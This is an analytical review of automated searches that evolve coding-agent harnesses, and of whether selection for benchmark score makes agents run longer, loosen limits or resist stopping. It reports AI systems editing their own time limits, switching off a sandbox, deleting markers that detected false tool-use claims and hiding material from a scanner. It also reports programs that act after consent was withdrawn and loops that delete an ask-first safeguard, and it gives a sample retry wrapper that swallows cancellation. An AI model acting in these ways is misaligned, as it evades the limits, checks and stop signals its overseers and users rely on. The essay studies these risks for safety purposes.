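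A user would often welcome the delay. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* gives an example from Self-HPO, whose harness differs from HPO's but also holds back submissions. The agent had to fix a fault in Sphinx, a program that produces software documentation. With the seed harness, it edited the right code and the existing tests passed, but it then submitted a written summary instead of the patch. The harness accepted the summary, so the attempt failed. With the evolved harness, the same trained model made the same mistake, but the harness returned a message that the submission contained no files. The model then produced the patch, checked it and solved the task.

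The extra check can also lose a correct patch. In HPO's printed code, the harness doesn't save a submission that it holds back, and the warning about the limit appears only if the agent has never submitted anything. If the harness holds back a correct patch and the model then works until the step limit without submitting again, the run ends with an empty result, whereas the seed would have accepted the patch. The check requires enough remaining budget, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

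The wording of the messages reflects the scoring rule. The reply to an empty patch includes the words "Do NOT give up", and the warning near the limit is that an empty result scores zero while a best guess might pass. This is good advice on a benchmark, but in ordinary use somebody would have to review the hurried patch.

### Checks before finishing and protection afterwards

Lin and colleagues started from a harness with a short prompt and a single tool, a command line. The search ran for ten rounds and ran each task twice per round. Each run had a one-hour limit, and the coding agent had a 300-turn limit. The search edited the prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that runs before or after model calls and tool use.

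Several edits make it harder for the agent to finish on weak evidence. New prompt rules instruct the model to reproduce the benchmark's likely checks before finishing. A middleware hook forces one such check when the agent tries to finish. Other middleware checks for signs that the agent has replaced the required test with an easier one.

One task shows why a longer run may be necessary. The agent had to estimate two quantities by running a long statistical simulation. In the earlier rounds, it used a shortcut to calculate them, started the simulation, stopped it after about three minutes and submitted the shortcut's answers. The grader reran the unfinished simulation, got absurd values and marked the task as failed. After the search added the new middleware and protection for the agent's scripts, the agent let the simulation finish and passed in both runs.

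Other edits protect finished work. In a graphics task, the agent produced the correct image and then deleted it while tidying up. The search then added a "publish guard" to the command-line tool, which blocks commands that would delete or reset files after they have passed a final check. This discourages the agent from continuing to change work that is ready to submit.

At first, the model could bypass the guard by adding an override word to its command. On a web-server task, it used the override to delete a working page and failed the task. The next edit removed the override for checked files. A search can therefore tighten a restriction as well as loosen one, if the tighter version solves more tasks.

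The search also let the model set a longer timeout for an individual command, and the harness advises it to run long jobs in the background. The middleware warns about repeated timeouts and errors, with a cap on the number of warnings per run.

To find out which parts raised the score, Lin and colleagues added each evolved component to the seed separately.

| Component added to the seed | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
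|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Command-line tool, with publish guard | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware, with finish hook | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

According to Lin and colleagues, the finish hook helped on the easy tasks but added turns on the hard ones, and the publish guard ended some hard tasks too early. The scores alone are weak evidence for either claim, because the middleware's loss on hard tasks is half a task out of 30, the tool's is one and a half, and the "easy" group has only four tasks. The combined result is more informative, because the gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but all four components together gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check again before finishing, so together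 they waste turns on repeated checks.

On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the search, the evolved harness used an average of 461,000 tokens per run, 12% fewer than the seed's 526,000. It solved 75.6% of the tasks and the seed solved 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The averages leave out runs that timed out, so they may miss some of the most persistent runs, but they are still good evidence that a search for a higher score can produce a design that does less work on a typical task.

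### Sorting the changes

The table groups the printed changes from three of the searches by their effect on a run.

| Effect | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agentic Harness Engineering | HPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Up to three attempts at a valid patch; a new call to the model after an overflow | – | – |
| Delayed finishing | Three attempts even if the first patch is valid | A forced check at the finish; warnings about substitute tests | One hold for an empty patch and one for the next submission |
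| Better use of a fixed budget | Results of earlier attempts in the next prompt | Longer command timeouts; background jobs; warnings about repeated errors | A warning near the limit; repair of a malformed patch |
| Earlier finishing | On Polyglot, a stop when all tests pass | A publish guard after a successful check | – |

All three searches produced a feature that can make a run longer. This fits the expectation that a success score favours persistence, and delayed finishing is the most consistent form of persistence across the searches. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine added whole new attempts, while in the other two the agent continues the same attempt after the harness prompts it to reconsider its decision to finish.

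The changes that extend a run are mostly small and bounded, except for the unbounded retry after an overflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents make at most three attempts, and HPO's harness holds back at most two submissions. Small bounds make sense if most of the benefit comes from the first few retries, but the score doesn't prove that selection produced them. A model writing a retry loop may set the limit at three because programmers often do.

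The entries for earlier finishing are evidence against the simple argument that selection always favours longer runs. Stopping when the tests pass saves time without lowering the score, and protecting finished work can raise the score.

### Where the changes came from

A feature can appear in a winning design because selection favoured it or because the proposer was likely to suggest it anyway. In these searches, people had already supplied some of the ideas.

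In HPO, the proposer is prompted to look for a weakness and design a remedy. One example in the prompt is to intercept a submission and return feedback so that the agent gets another turn, which the selected harness does. Before the second round of Agentic Harness Engineering, a research agent searched the web for methods used by leading coding agents, with instructions to look specifically for checks before completion, loop detection and retry rules. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the seed's code already imported the function that compares tied patches, although the main routine didn't use it. The recurrence of these features across searches is therefore weaker evidence for selection than if each search had discovered them independently.

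HPO also requires each new candidate to keep all of its parent's methods and add exactly one mechanism. A proposer can therefore add a check to the harness, or a rule that ends runs sooner, but it can't remove a check that has become unnecessary.

The evidence a proposer reads also affects the designs it proposes. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent may edit itself after studying one failed run, two of its own runs on different tasks, or its run alongside another agent's on the same task. At least one run must be a failure. When the search chooses which task to test next, it gives extra weight to tasks that at least one agent has failed. Liu and colleagues show that these comparisons can help an agent find the cause of a failure. But a success that took a lot of needless work can't prompt an edit by itself.

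HPO's second round goes further by searching only on tasks that the model never solved during the preceding training. An additional check can rescue a run on such a task but has few correct answers there to spoil, so the search may not detect any harm the check does on easier tasks. The results for Self-HPO, which chooses its tasks in the same way, may show this harm. The final agent's success rate was 2.2 points lower on tasks that the original agent had solved in all eight attempts. The cause is unclear because the model had changed as well as the harness, and success rates on tasks chosen for a perfect record usually fall slightly when the tasks are repeated.

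Agentic Harness Engineering creates some pressure in the other direction, because it counts a timeout as a failure and tells the proposer to find out why the agent ran out of time. It also asks the proposer to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. The proposer correctly predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the breakages, so it was poor at anticipating side effects even on the tasks the search measured.

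The printed designs are also a selected sample. Zhang and colleagues give the full series of edits for the best agent on each benchmark, which on SWE-bench was one of 80 the search produced. HPO tried six harnesses in each of two rounds, and its diff shows the winner of the second round. The rejected designs may have retried more, or they may have lost because they stopped sooner. To measure the effect of selection, somebody would have to compare the share of all proposed edits that add persistence with the share among the edits that survived. If the two shares were equal, the persistence would come from the proposer and not from the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is well suited to this test because it contains the weaker agents as well as the best ones.

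### Runs that reached their limits

The printed code changes and benchmark results for the Darwin Gödel Machine, Agentic Harness Engineering and HPO show no design that continued past a limit meant to end its run. All three searches tested their agents under limits. Zhang and colleagues set a strict time limit on each sandboxed execution, and HPO kept the step limit fixed during the search.

When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more room to reason than it had during the search, more runs reached the one-hour limit. The evolved harness gained only 2.3 points over the seed, compared with 7.3 at the original setting. The timeout worked as intended, and runs that reached the limit were scored as failures.

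This is only weak evidence that the evolved designs respect limits, because the reported benchmark scores don't show whether an agent was about to stop when the timeout ended its run or would have continued.

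## When a search can change the limits on a run

An outside timeout ends a run regardless of the agent's design, but a search that can rewrite the harness can also rewrite the limits in it. The search favors looser limits only if they raise the score, which depends on what the agent does when it can run longer and on what enforces the limit.

### Four behaviours toward a limit

An agent can use its whole budget without breaking any rule, by working until its last permitted step and then stopping. This raises its score if the extra work turns some failures into successes, so selection favours this behaviour on tasks where success is uncertain.

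**Asking for more.** A coding agent that is running short of time might tell its user that a build needs another hour. Most users would want it to ask. On most benchmarks, though, nobody is there to answer, so the request uses up a turn and gains nothing, and selection should weakly disfavour it. If a program grants every request automatically, asking raises the score just as a higher limit would.

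If a design may edit its turn limit, a search might raise that limit from 50 to 200. The change raises the score, and selection therefore favours it, if the old limit was cutting off runs that would have succeeded and no other limit ends them first.

An agent whose design isn't allowed to edit a limit could still get around it by starting a process that survives the timeout, or by handing work to a subordinate agent whose turns the cap doesn't count. This raises the score only if the workaround succeeds and the evaluator accepts the result. The search therefore selects for successful workarounds that the evaluator misses, and against those it detects and scores zero.

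Real cases can be hard to classify. In Agentic Harness Engineering, the evolved harness includes advice to run long jobs in the background, where the timeout on a single command no longer stops them. The advice is reasonable because that timeout exists mainly to keep a stuck command from blocking the agent, but following it also removes one limit that would have ended a runaway job.

"May edit" is also ambiguous, because it can be technically possible to change a file in ways the rules forbid. Who makes the change matters too. An agent that raises its own cap during a run is resisting being stopped, but a search that raises the cap between runs with permission is not, because the new cap still ends the next run.

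### One design under two rules

Suppose a harness makes $k$ attempts at a task, compares the results and submits the best one at the end, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent does. Assume that each attempt takes 10 minutes and succeeds independently with probability 0.3, and that the comparison takes no time and always picks a correct answer if there is one.

Under the first rule, the evaluator stops every run at 35 minutes and counts a timeout as a failure. Three attempts finish in time, but a fourth would end at 40 minutes, so the evaluator would stop the agent before it submitted anything. Under the second rule, the 35-minute limit is set by a line in the harness that the search may change, and runs are not penalized for taking longer.

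| Attempts before submitting | Time needed | Success rate, enforced limit | Success rate, editable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 0 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 60 minutes | 0 | 0.88 |

A search under the first rule settles on three attempts, because a proposal to make four would fail every task and the search would discard it. Under the second rule, a longer limit never lowers the score, and the same search gains 10 points by raising the limit to 45 minutes and making a fourth attempt, then another 12 by going to 65 minutes and six attempts.

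In practice, attempts vary in length. Let $S_k$ be the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and let $F_k(L)$ be the chance that all $k$ finish within the limit $L$. If success and speed are independent, the score is

$$S_k \, F_k(L)$$

With an enforced limit, another attempt raises $S_k$ but lowers $F_k(L)$. A fourth attempt multiplies $S_k$ by about 1.16, so it helps only if the chance of finishing in time falls by less than about 14%. With an editable limit, the search can raise $L$ until $F_k(L)$ is close to 1, and then only $S_k$ matters.

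An enforced limit also favors designs that have something to submit when time runs out. For example, as the limit approaches, HPO's harness warns the model to submit its best edit.

But an outside limit can hide how long a design would otherwise run. Suppose the harness submits as soon as an attempt passes a perfect check. Under the 35-minute rule, it solves 66% of tasks whether its own cap is three attempts or fifty, because only three fit, so the search does not favor the lower cap. If somebody later uses the harness with the cap of fifty and no outside timeout, a task that the model cannot solve will take all fifty attempts, or more than eight hours.

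Many systems have both kinds of limit, an editable one inside an enforced one. If the harness in the table had an internal limit of 25 minutes, the search would gain from raising it to 35 minutes but not from raising it further. Longer runs also usually mean that researchers can test fewer candidates for the same money. Lin and colleagues needed about 32 hours for ten rounds, even with up to 96 runs at once. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep limits short, but the score that the proposer is trying to raise doesn't include the cost of longer runs.

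### Where actual systems put their limits

Lin and colleagues allowed their search to write only inside a folder containing the harness. The run records, the program that checks results and the model configuration were read-only. They say this prevents the search from disabling the checker, swapping the model or raising the reasoning budget, which controls how much the model may think before it acts. They wanted to ensure that any gain came from the harness, but the rule also stops the search from raising its score by using more computation per step.

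Part of this protection appears to be an instruction rather than a technical barrier. The prompt for the agent that revises the harness allows it to change the coding agent's configuration file. In this framework, such files have fields for the model's settings and the maximum number of iterations. The prompt forbids changing the model's settings, on the grounds that such changes cause failures that are hard to diagnose. It doesn't mention the maximum number of iterations, though a general ban on modifying "infrastructure" might cover it. None of the printed edits changes that number.

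Lin and colleagues also write that the step budget and task timeout were "fitted" to GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting during the search. This probably means that the harness adapted to limits people had chosen, not that the search lengthened them. The evaluator enforced the one-hour timeout, and each task's sandbox also lasted only an hour. An enforced limit stops a search from giving agents more time, but researchers can still raise it, as Lin and colleagues did when they extended the timeout to an hour for their experiments.

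The search raised one limit that it was allowed to edit, the timeout on individual commands. The seed's default of five minutes was too short for some installations, so after the first round the search let the model request a longer one, up to a higher maximum. It predicted that this change and new advice on background jobs would fix eight tasks. In the same round, it added prompt rules about budgeting time and when to stop. It thus loosened a limit inside the harness while helping the agent work within the one-hour limit outside it, as the numerical example would predict. Both changes went into the same test, so the score doesn't show how much the longer timeout contributed.

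The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar division. Zhang and colleagues imposed its time limit to reduce the risk of "resource exhaustion or unbounded behavior". The agents also couldn't modify the process that chose which of them to develop further. But the cap of three attempts was in the agent's own code, where a later edit could have raised it. A much higher cap would have helped only if the extra attempts finished within the time limit.

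*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that edits components attached to fixed points in the agent's loop. Each benchmark determines the maximum number of steps, from 15 on ALFWorld to 200 on SWE-bench Verified. Within that maximum, the search can change the rules that keep an agent from looping or overspending, and the proposer's prompt encourages it to try changing "a runloop parameter" if the evidence supports this. Before accepting a candidate, a program checks that its description is complete, that its code works and that it doesn't fail tasks the harness had already solved. The program doesn't check whether the candidate has weakened a limit.

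On ALFWorld, 89% of the failures that Chen and colleagues classified came from the agent searching inefficiently or reaching the step limit. For GPT-5.4, the automated design search added a component that manages the step budget. For the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, it changed "execution budgets" and repaired tool calls that the model had failed to issue properly, and success rose from 53% to 97%. The description is unclear about whether the search raised the maximum or divided the same steps differently, and other edits contributed to the gain. Some runs still ran out of steps at the end of the search, so it had not removed the limit altogether.

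In the same project, a search discarded a budget control. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77.7% to 74.8% in the ninth round. The search attributed the drop to changes to the prompt and to a component that managed the budget. In the tenth round it removed that component, restored the earlier configuration and added a better tool for reading Wikipedia, and the score rose to 79.6%. The new tool probably explains most of the rise. Still, the search evaluated the budget control only by its effect on the score, and it would presumably have evaluated a safety control added by people the same way if it had been allowed to edit it.

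*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) compared nine models at running a design search. Every model started from the same minimal harness and improved it for a fixed second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did the tasks. Each task run was limited to 300 steps and one hour. One of the searching models, Kimi K2.7 Code, got its best result with a planner for the step budget. It then tried seven more changes, including different step limits, and none improved the score. A search that is free to loosen a limit therefore does not always get better results by doing so.

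| System | Limit | Who set it | What the search did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering | One hour per task | Researchers | Worked within it |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Five minutes per command by default | Seed design | Raised it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Strict time limit per execution | Researchers | No reported change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Three attempts per task | The search | Wrote it into the harness |
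| HarnessX | 15 to 200 steps per task | Benchmark | No reported change to the maximum |
| Evo-Bench | 300 steps and one hour per task | Researchers | No reported change |

None of these projects reports a search that broke its rules by extending the overall limit on a run. This is weak evidence about what a search would do if it could, because people usually prevented the search from changing that limit. The command timeout is better evidence because the search could edit that limit and raised it.

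### Selection or one model's choice

Discussions of agents that escape their limits often cite two early cases. *The AI Scientist* (2024) described a system from Sakana AI and academic collaborators that proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers about the results. The researchers limited how long an experiment could run. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

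A language model received a task and an error, and editing the limit was one way to deal with the error. It may have learned to do this from human programmers, who often increase a timeout when their code is slow. The researchers were not producing successive versions of the system and keeping those that had extended their time, so the case shows that a model can propose such a change without selection for it, at least when the limit is in a file it can edit.

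The *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is closer to a design search. It started with a program that prompts a language model to improve other programs, scores the suggestions and keeps the best. It then applied that program to itself. A setting in the code ran the generated programs in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do to the rest of the computer. In a small share of cases, the model generated code that switched the sandbox off.

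This case involved a search, but it isn't good evidence that selection favours removing safeguards, because the count covered what the model proposed, not what survived by scoring higher. It shows that a search will occasionally receive proposals to remove a safeguard. If the removal doesn't affect the score, it can survive by accident when it comes with a useful change. If it makes programs faster or prevents errors, selection will favour it.

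A side experiment from 2025 is better evidence of selection. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. The detector relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote to a log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. As in the earlier cases, a model proposed the edit, but this time the score directly rewarded it. The marker code helped detect false claims and did not limit a run, but a time limit in editable code would be exposed to the same pressure.

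In 2026, Huang and colleagues used a scanner to look for leaked benchmark answers in the material that agents retrieved. Only one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, tried to hide such material from the scanner, which it was not allowed to change. The researchers discovered this by auditing the full records of the runs, and they set the scores of the affected trials to zero. Without the audit, the scoring could have rewarded the evasion.

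Selection and a model's own choices can therefore combine. A search over many rounds gives the model many chances to suggest changes it would rarely suggest in a single run, and the score helps determine which of them are kept.

### Agents that stop early

Raising a limit does not automatically produce longer runs, because agents often leave much of their budget unused. Huang and colleagues gave each searching model up to 20 rounds of evaluation, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 rounds, and Kimi took just 549 steps. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 steps.

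Huang and colleagues attribute most of the early stops to invalid code or to reasoning that had stopped making progress. Using more of the budget did not guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, but Kimi came eighth, while Qwen3.7-Max came fourth despite stopping early. Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 both got better results with 48 hours and 20 rounds than with half as much. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

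Continuing could also make the final result worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro's best harness scored 46.5 in the third round, but the model kept revising and submitted one that scored 42.6. It had tried to stop earlier, and its last two evaluations tested unchanged code. Qwen3.6-27B's score similarly fell from 49.7 in its tenth round to 45.4 in its eighteenth. Kimi avoided this by going back to its best version before submitting.

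These figures describe the models that ran the searches, not the agents they designed, but they are still evidence against assuming that a language model will use all of whatever it is allowed. If a model tends to stop early, though, a search could exploit that, because a harness that prompts the model to continue may solve more tasks.

In its eleventh round, DeepSeek V4 Pro required the agent to make at least three searches before answering. The runs took three times as long, and the score fell to 42.5. The score did not count time directly, but slower runs could still reach the one-hour cap on each task and use up more of the design search's 48 hours.

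## How selection for persistence could affect user interruptions

Ordinary benchmarks contain no interruptions, so selection can change how designs respond to interruptions only indirectly, through features that affect the score. This is true even when the search can edit the rules for ending a run, as it can in *Scale and Selection* (2026), which searches over harnesses for robot agents and scores each harness by the number of tasks it solves. Researchers who want to test interruptions have to add them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), for example, takes tasks from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, and adds simulated users who extend, revise or retract part of their request during the run.

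### Selecting one trait and changing another

The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes the average of a trait. Let $z$ be a trait of a design, and let $w$ be its fitness, meaning how many descendants it leaves. In one generation, selection changes the average of $z$ by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance is positive if designs with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, whatever the reason.

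Suppose that half the designs in a population have a wrapper that catches every error and tries again. Designs with the wrapper score 0.70, the others score 0.60, and each design leaves descendants in proportion to its score. Let $z$ be 1 for a design with the wrapper and 0 for one without. The average score is 0.65 and the covariance between $z$ and score is 0.025, so the wrapper's share rises by $0.025/0.65$ in one generation, from 50% to 53.8%. Each generation multiplies the ratio of designs with the wrapper to designs without it by $0.70/0.60$. After ten generations the ratio is about 4.7 to 1, and 82% of designs have the wrapper. The wrapper spreads at this rate however it handles a cancel signal, because only the scores determine how many descendants each design leaves.

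Quantitative geneticists call a change in one trait that results from selection on another a correlated response. Breeders who selected dairy cows for milk yield, for example, also got cows with lower fertility. Here the second trait is $y$, the share of interruptions that a design obeys. If a share $p$ of designs have the wrapper, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for designs with and without it, selection changes average obedience by

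$$\Delta \bar y = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1-w_0)(y_1-y_0)}{\bar w}$$

The table applies this to the same population under three assumptions about the wrapper.

| Obeyed with wrapper | Obeyed without | Average at the start | Average after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

There is good evidence that $w_1 - w_0$ is positive for many kinds of retrying. But nobody has measured $y_1 - y_0$ for designs produced by a search. The sign of that difference determines whether selection makes agents harder or easier to stop.

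Price's full equation has a second term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar w$, that accounts for differences between parents and their offspring. In a design search, these differences come from the proposer's edits. A proposer that writes careless error handling could therefore reduce obedience even if selection had no effect on it, and a careful proposer could increase it.

Real searches rarely let designs reproduce in proportion to their scores. Most build on the best design so far, which makes the process faster and more dependent on luck. If one design with the wrapper and one without it each ran once on 89 tasks, the one with the wrapper would score higher about nine times in ten. The winner would also pass on all its other features, including any faults in how it handles a stop.

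### A retry wrapper that swallows the signal

In Python, a program cancels an asynchronous task by raising an error, CancelledError, at the point where the task is waiting. Sonar, a company that makes tools for finding faults in code, has a rule that the task may catch this error to clean up briefly but should then raise it again. Otherwise the rest of the program gets no signal that the task is stopping, and the task may keep running.

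The following wrapper is a constructed example and doesn't come from any search.

```python
async def run_with_retries(step):
    for attempt in range(50):
        try:
            return await step()
        except BaseException as error:
            log(error)
            await asyncio.sleep(1)
```

Suppose the user presses Esc while `step()` is running a test suite, and the harness responds by cancelling the task. The wrapper catches the cancellation, logs it as a failure, waits a second and starts the tests again. If the user happens to press Esc during the one-second wait, the agent does stop, because the wait is outside the `try` block. The fault would therefore seem intermittent, and a developer could easily miss it. The repair is to let cancellation through before handling other errors:

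```python
        except asyncio.CancelledError:
            raise
        except Exception as error:
            log(error)
            await asyncio.sleep(1)
```

If nothing cancels a task during the benchmark, the two versions should get practically the same score.

An older version of Python's *asyncio exceptions* recommends this repair. CancelledError was then a subclass of Exception, so the common line `except Exception` caught it too. In a 2018 discussion on Python's bug tracker, one developer complained that this often happened in other people's libraries, where it was hard to control. Python 3.8 removed CancelledError from that class in 2019. A wrapper now has this fault only if it catches the cancellation with BaseException, a bare `except`, or CancelledError itself, and doesn't raise it again. This makes the fault less likely in new code, though a proposer trying to keep every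 error from ending a run might still write it.

The harness that runs a model can also handle a user's stop as a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists cases in which this happens while the harness is waiting to retry or switching to a backup model. Nested retries create more places for it to happen. Crewroom, the desktop harness that the catalogue draws on, could try a failing request three times in each of six rounds. If only the inner loop of such a harness checked for cancellation, the harness could abandon the current request after a stop and then begin the next round.

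### Finish checks, saved state and prompts

When an agent obeys a typed request to stop, its harness may treat this as an ordinary finish. Suppose a user types "stop, leave it as it is" while the agent is editing code. The model replies with a short message and no tool request, which many harnesses take to mean that the task is finished. A finish check like those that several searches added could then find changed code without fresh test results and send the agent back to work. To avoid this, the check would need a signal that the user had asked for the stop. Barbaste and colleagues include such checks among 29 design patterns that recur in coding harnesses, so the problem would not be limited to designs found by search. The problem would be brief if the check could act only once or twice, as in the harness that HPO found.

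Saved state creates a different problem, because a harness may be unable to tell a deliberate stop from a crash. Suppose a harness writes a marker when a job begins, deletes it only when the job finishes normally, and uses any remaining marker to resume after a crash. If the user's stop leaves the marker in place, the next launch restarts the job that the user cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists this case as a belief that tests have not confirmed. Resuming is useful on a benchmark where runs sometimes crash, so a search could favour harnesses that can do it. In the harness of *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves solutions to data-analysis tasks, checkpoints let an interrupted run resume, and completion checks can return control to the agent when it asks to finish. People built that harness, and nothing suggests that it mishandles a stop.

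A search can also change the prompt. An instruction to continue until all tests pass may raise the score of a model that tends to give up early. If the user later asks the model to stop, the two instructions conflict. No code prevents the model from stopping, so the outcome depends on whether it gives priority to the user's latest message or to the prompt. It might also compromise by running the tests one last time before it stops.

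### Processes that outlive the run

When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts a separate process, which may start others. Ending the harness may not end these processes. Even a kill signal that a program can't catch or ignore ends only the process that receives it. To stop them all, the harness usually has to put them in a group and send the signal to the whole group.

ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes an agent framework that failed to stop a running command. An operator approved a command that would do nothing for 120 seconds, then pressed Stop. The screen showed the command as interrupted, but the shell and its child process were still running. The framework ran tools on a separate thread, which Python can't safely kill, so on a stop it abandoned the thread and ignored any later output. This kept the conversation in order but didn't end the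 command.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found a similar fault in its tests of Crewroom. In a mode that runs a single task from the command line, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced a report that the command had been aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. In another test, the harness reported that a command had reached its three-second timeout, but the command kept running and delayed the end of the turn until 45 seconds had passed. The model and the user were therefore both misinformed about whether the work had stopped.

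In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six agent frameworks, using short scripts with no language model. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools written as asynchronous functions stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but equivalent code failed to stop in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't cancel, whereas in CrewAI the caller waits past the deadline while the action goes ahead. The damage is usually limited to the action in progress, but that action could be a payment or an email.

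These results don't transfer directly to the main coding agents, because Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they examined uses a general-purpose agent framework. The harnesses also differ in how they handle background processes. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that the Claude and Gemini agents leave them behind, while Codex cleans them up.

People wrote all this code, so stopping can be faulty without a search. But a search could make an existing fault matter more often. Agentic Harness Engineering, for example, advised its agent to run long jobs in the background. If a harness's stop code ends only the foreground command, each additional background job is another process that can survive a stop. Selection would then have made the agent harder to stop, even though the stop code hadn't changed.

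### Safeguards that cost time

Some features that let a person say no affect the score, because using them takes up steps. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested what happens to such features in 411 improvement loops. Most of the loops repeatedly proposed deleting one of four written safeguards from an agent's instructions, and a rule called an acceptance gate determined whether to keep each deletion.

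In one environment, the agent cleared old entries from a simulated computer system, and one of its four safeguards required it to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. When limited to three steps per task, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Even a gate that required a statistically significant gain in success accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the ask-first rule from the full set of safeguards. For three of the models, the ask-first rule was the only safeguard that prevented harm by itself.

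Loops that scored changes more precisely were more likely to lose their protection against harmful deletions. So and colleagues gave the agent a fourth step, which let it use the safeguards without lowering its success rate. They then made asking lower the success rate again by having some owners never reply. When the drop was 15 points, all six loops that tested each change on 40 tasks lost the protection. None of the six loops that used 20 tasks did, because 20 tasks were too few to reliably detect the gain from removing the rule.

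Checking for a cancel signal takes almost no time, so it is more like the safeguards in the second environment, where the agent used simulated phone and web apps and the safeguards hardly affected success. There, a gate that accepted any higher score kept 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly by chance, while a gate that required a statistically significant increase kept 4%. Code that doesn't affect the score may therefore survive if no proposer touches it, but a simple gate gives it little protection from a bad edit. These loops don't measure how often such edits occur, because the researchers chose the deletions. In 18 other loops, a model rewrote the instructions freely. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but seven of the ten safety edits that the gates accepted relaxed a check.

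### Why stopping might stay the same or improve

Benchmarks sometimes test cancellation even though they weren't designed to. Harnesses often enforce their own timeouts by cancelling tasks that run too long. In Python, the usual function for this cancels the task and then waits for it to end. A wrapper that suppressed the cancellation would let a stuck command run past its limit, which could use up the time for the whole benchmark task and lower the score. Selection would then favour a version of the wrapper that lets the cancellation through. This pressure is absent if the only timeout comes from outside the harness and destroys the entire sandbox, because that works however badly the harness handles cancellation.

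In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a coordinating model can cancel another agent's subtask if it is looping or has gone to the wrong website. The harness then kills the process and frees the worker for another subtask. If cancellation didn't work, the worker would stay occupied and the system would probably solve fewer tasks. A search that selects for solved tasks would therefore probably favor designs in which cancellation works, but a user's stop request might run through different code.

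Proposers may also copy good code. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide for software developers, shows a harness that waits for a safe point, such as the end of a tool call, before it cancels. If the wait takes too long, it cancels immediately. A proposer that has learned from examples like this could add sound cancellation along with a retry loop. Developers do copy one another, since Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word. But finish guards can spread by copying just as easily.

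Not every search produces a more persistent agent. The evolved design in *StarHarness* (2026) raised the score on ITBench, a set of 40 tasks about faults in computer systems, from 40% to 75%, while reducing the average run from 25.2 turns to 22.1 and the cost per task by 17%. On some of the tasks where it did worse, the agent kept investigating after it had found the immediate cause. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), the evolved designs completed more of their attempts, and some of the edits changed how a run is finalised. Learning to conclude a run is different from obeying a user, but these searches give little reason to expect agents to become worse at stopping.

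Finally, the stop code may be outside the part of the program that the search can edit. In that case it won't change, but it may not stop new features such as background jobs.

### The nearest before-and-after tests

No published experiment appears to have compared how a seed design and the design that a search made from it respond to the same stop signals. Several studies have compared agents' overall safety before and after self-improvement. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-improving agents (32%) and 833 in the same number of attempts by unchanged agents (24%). These totals cover many kinds of harm, so they are weak evidence about interruptions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that even a harmless-looking step that combines several answers can increase the rate of unsafe behaviour. This looks like a correlated response, since such steps are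 usually added to improve accuracy.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In one of its tests, small programs acted for a simulated user who could grant and withdraw consent. Programs received a penalty of 12 units for asking the user and one for acting. The search started with correct programs, and three language models edited them over 12 generations to reduce the penalty, with instructions to preserve all the consent rules. For the first three generations, the search tested new programs on only four of the eight kinds of situation that the rules covered.

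By the third generation, only 15.3% of the 72 programs always had valid consent when they acted in a hidden set of tests. Many saved the user's consent and reused it. In one recorded case, the user withdrew consent after two of four requests to publish something, but the program carried out all four. The repaired version refused the last two, but its cost on the same requests rose from 16 units to 50. The full tests began in the fourth generation, and the share of programs that always had valid consent rose only to 33.3% by the twelfth, partly because the search kept the current program whenever it and all its proposed replacements failed.

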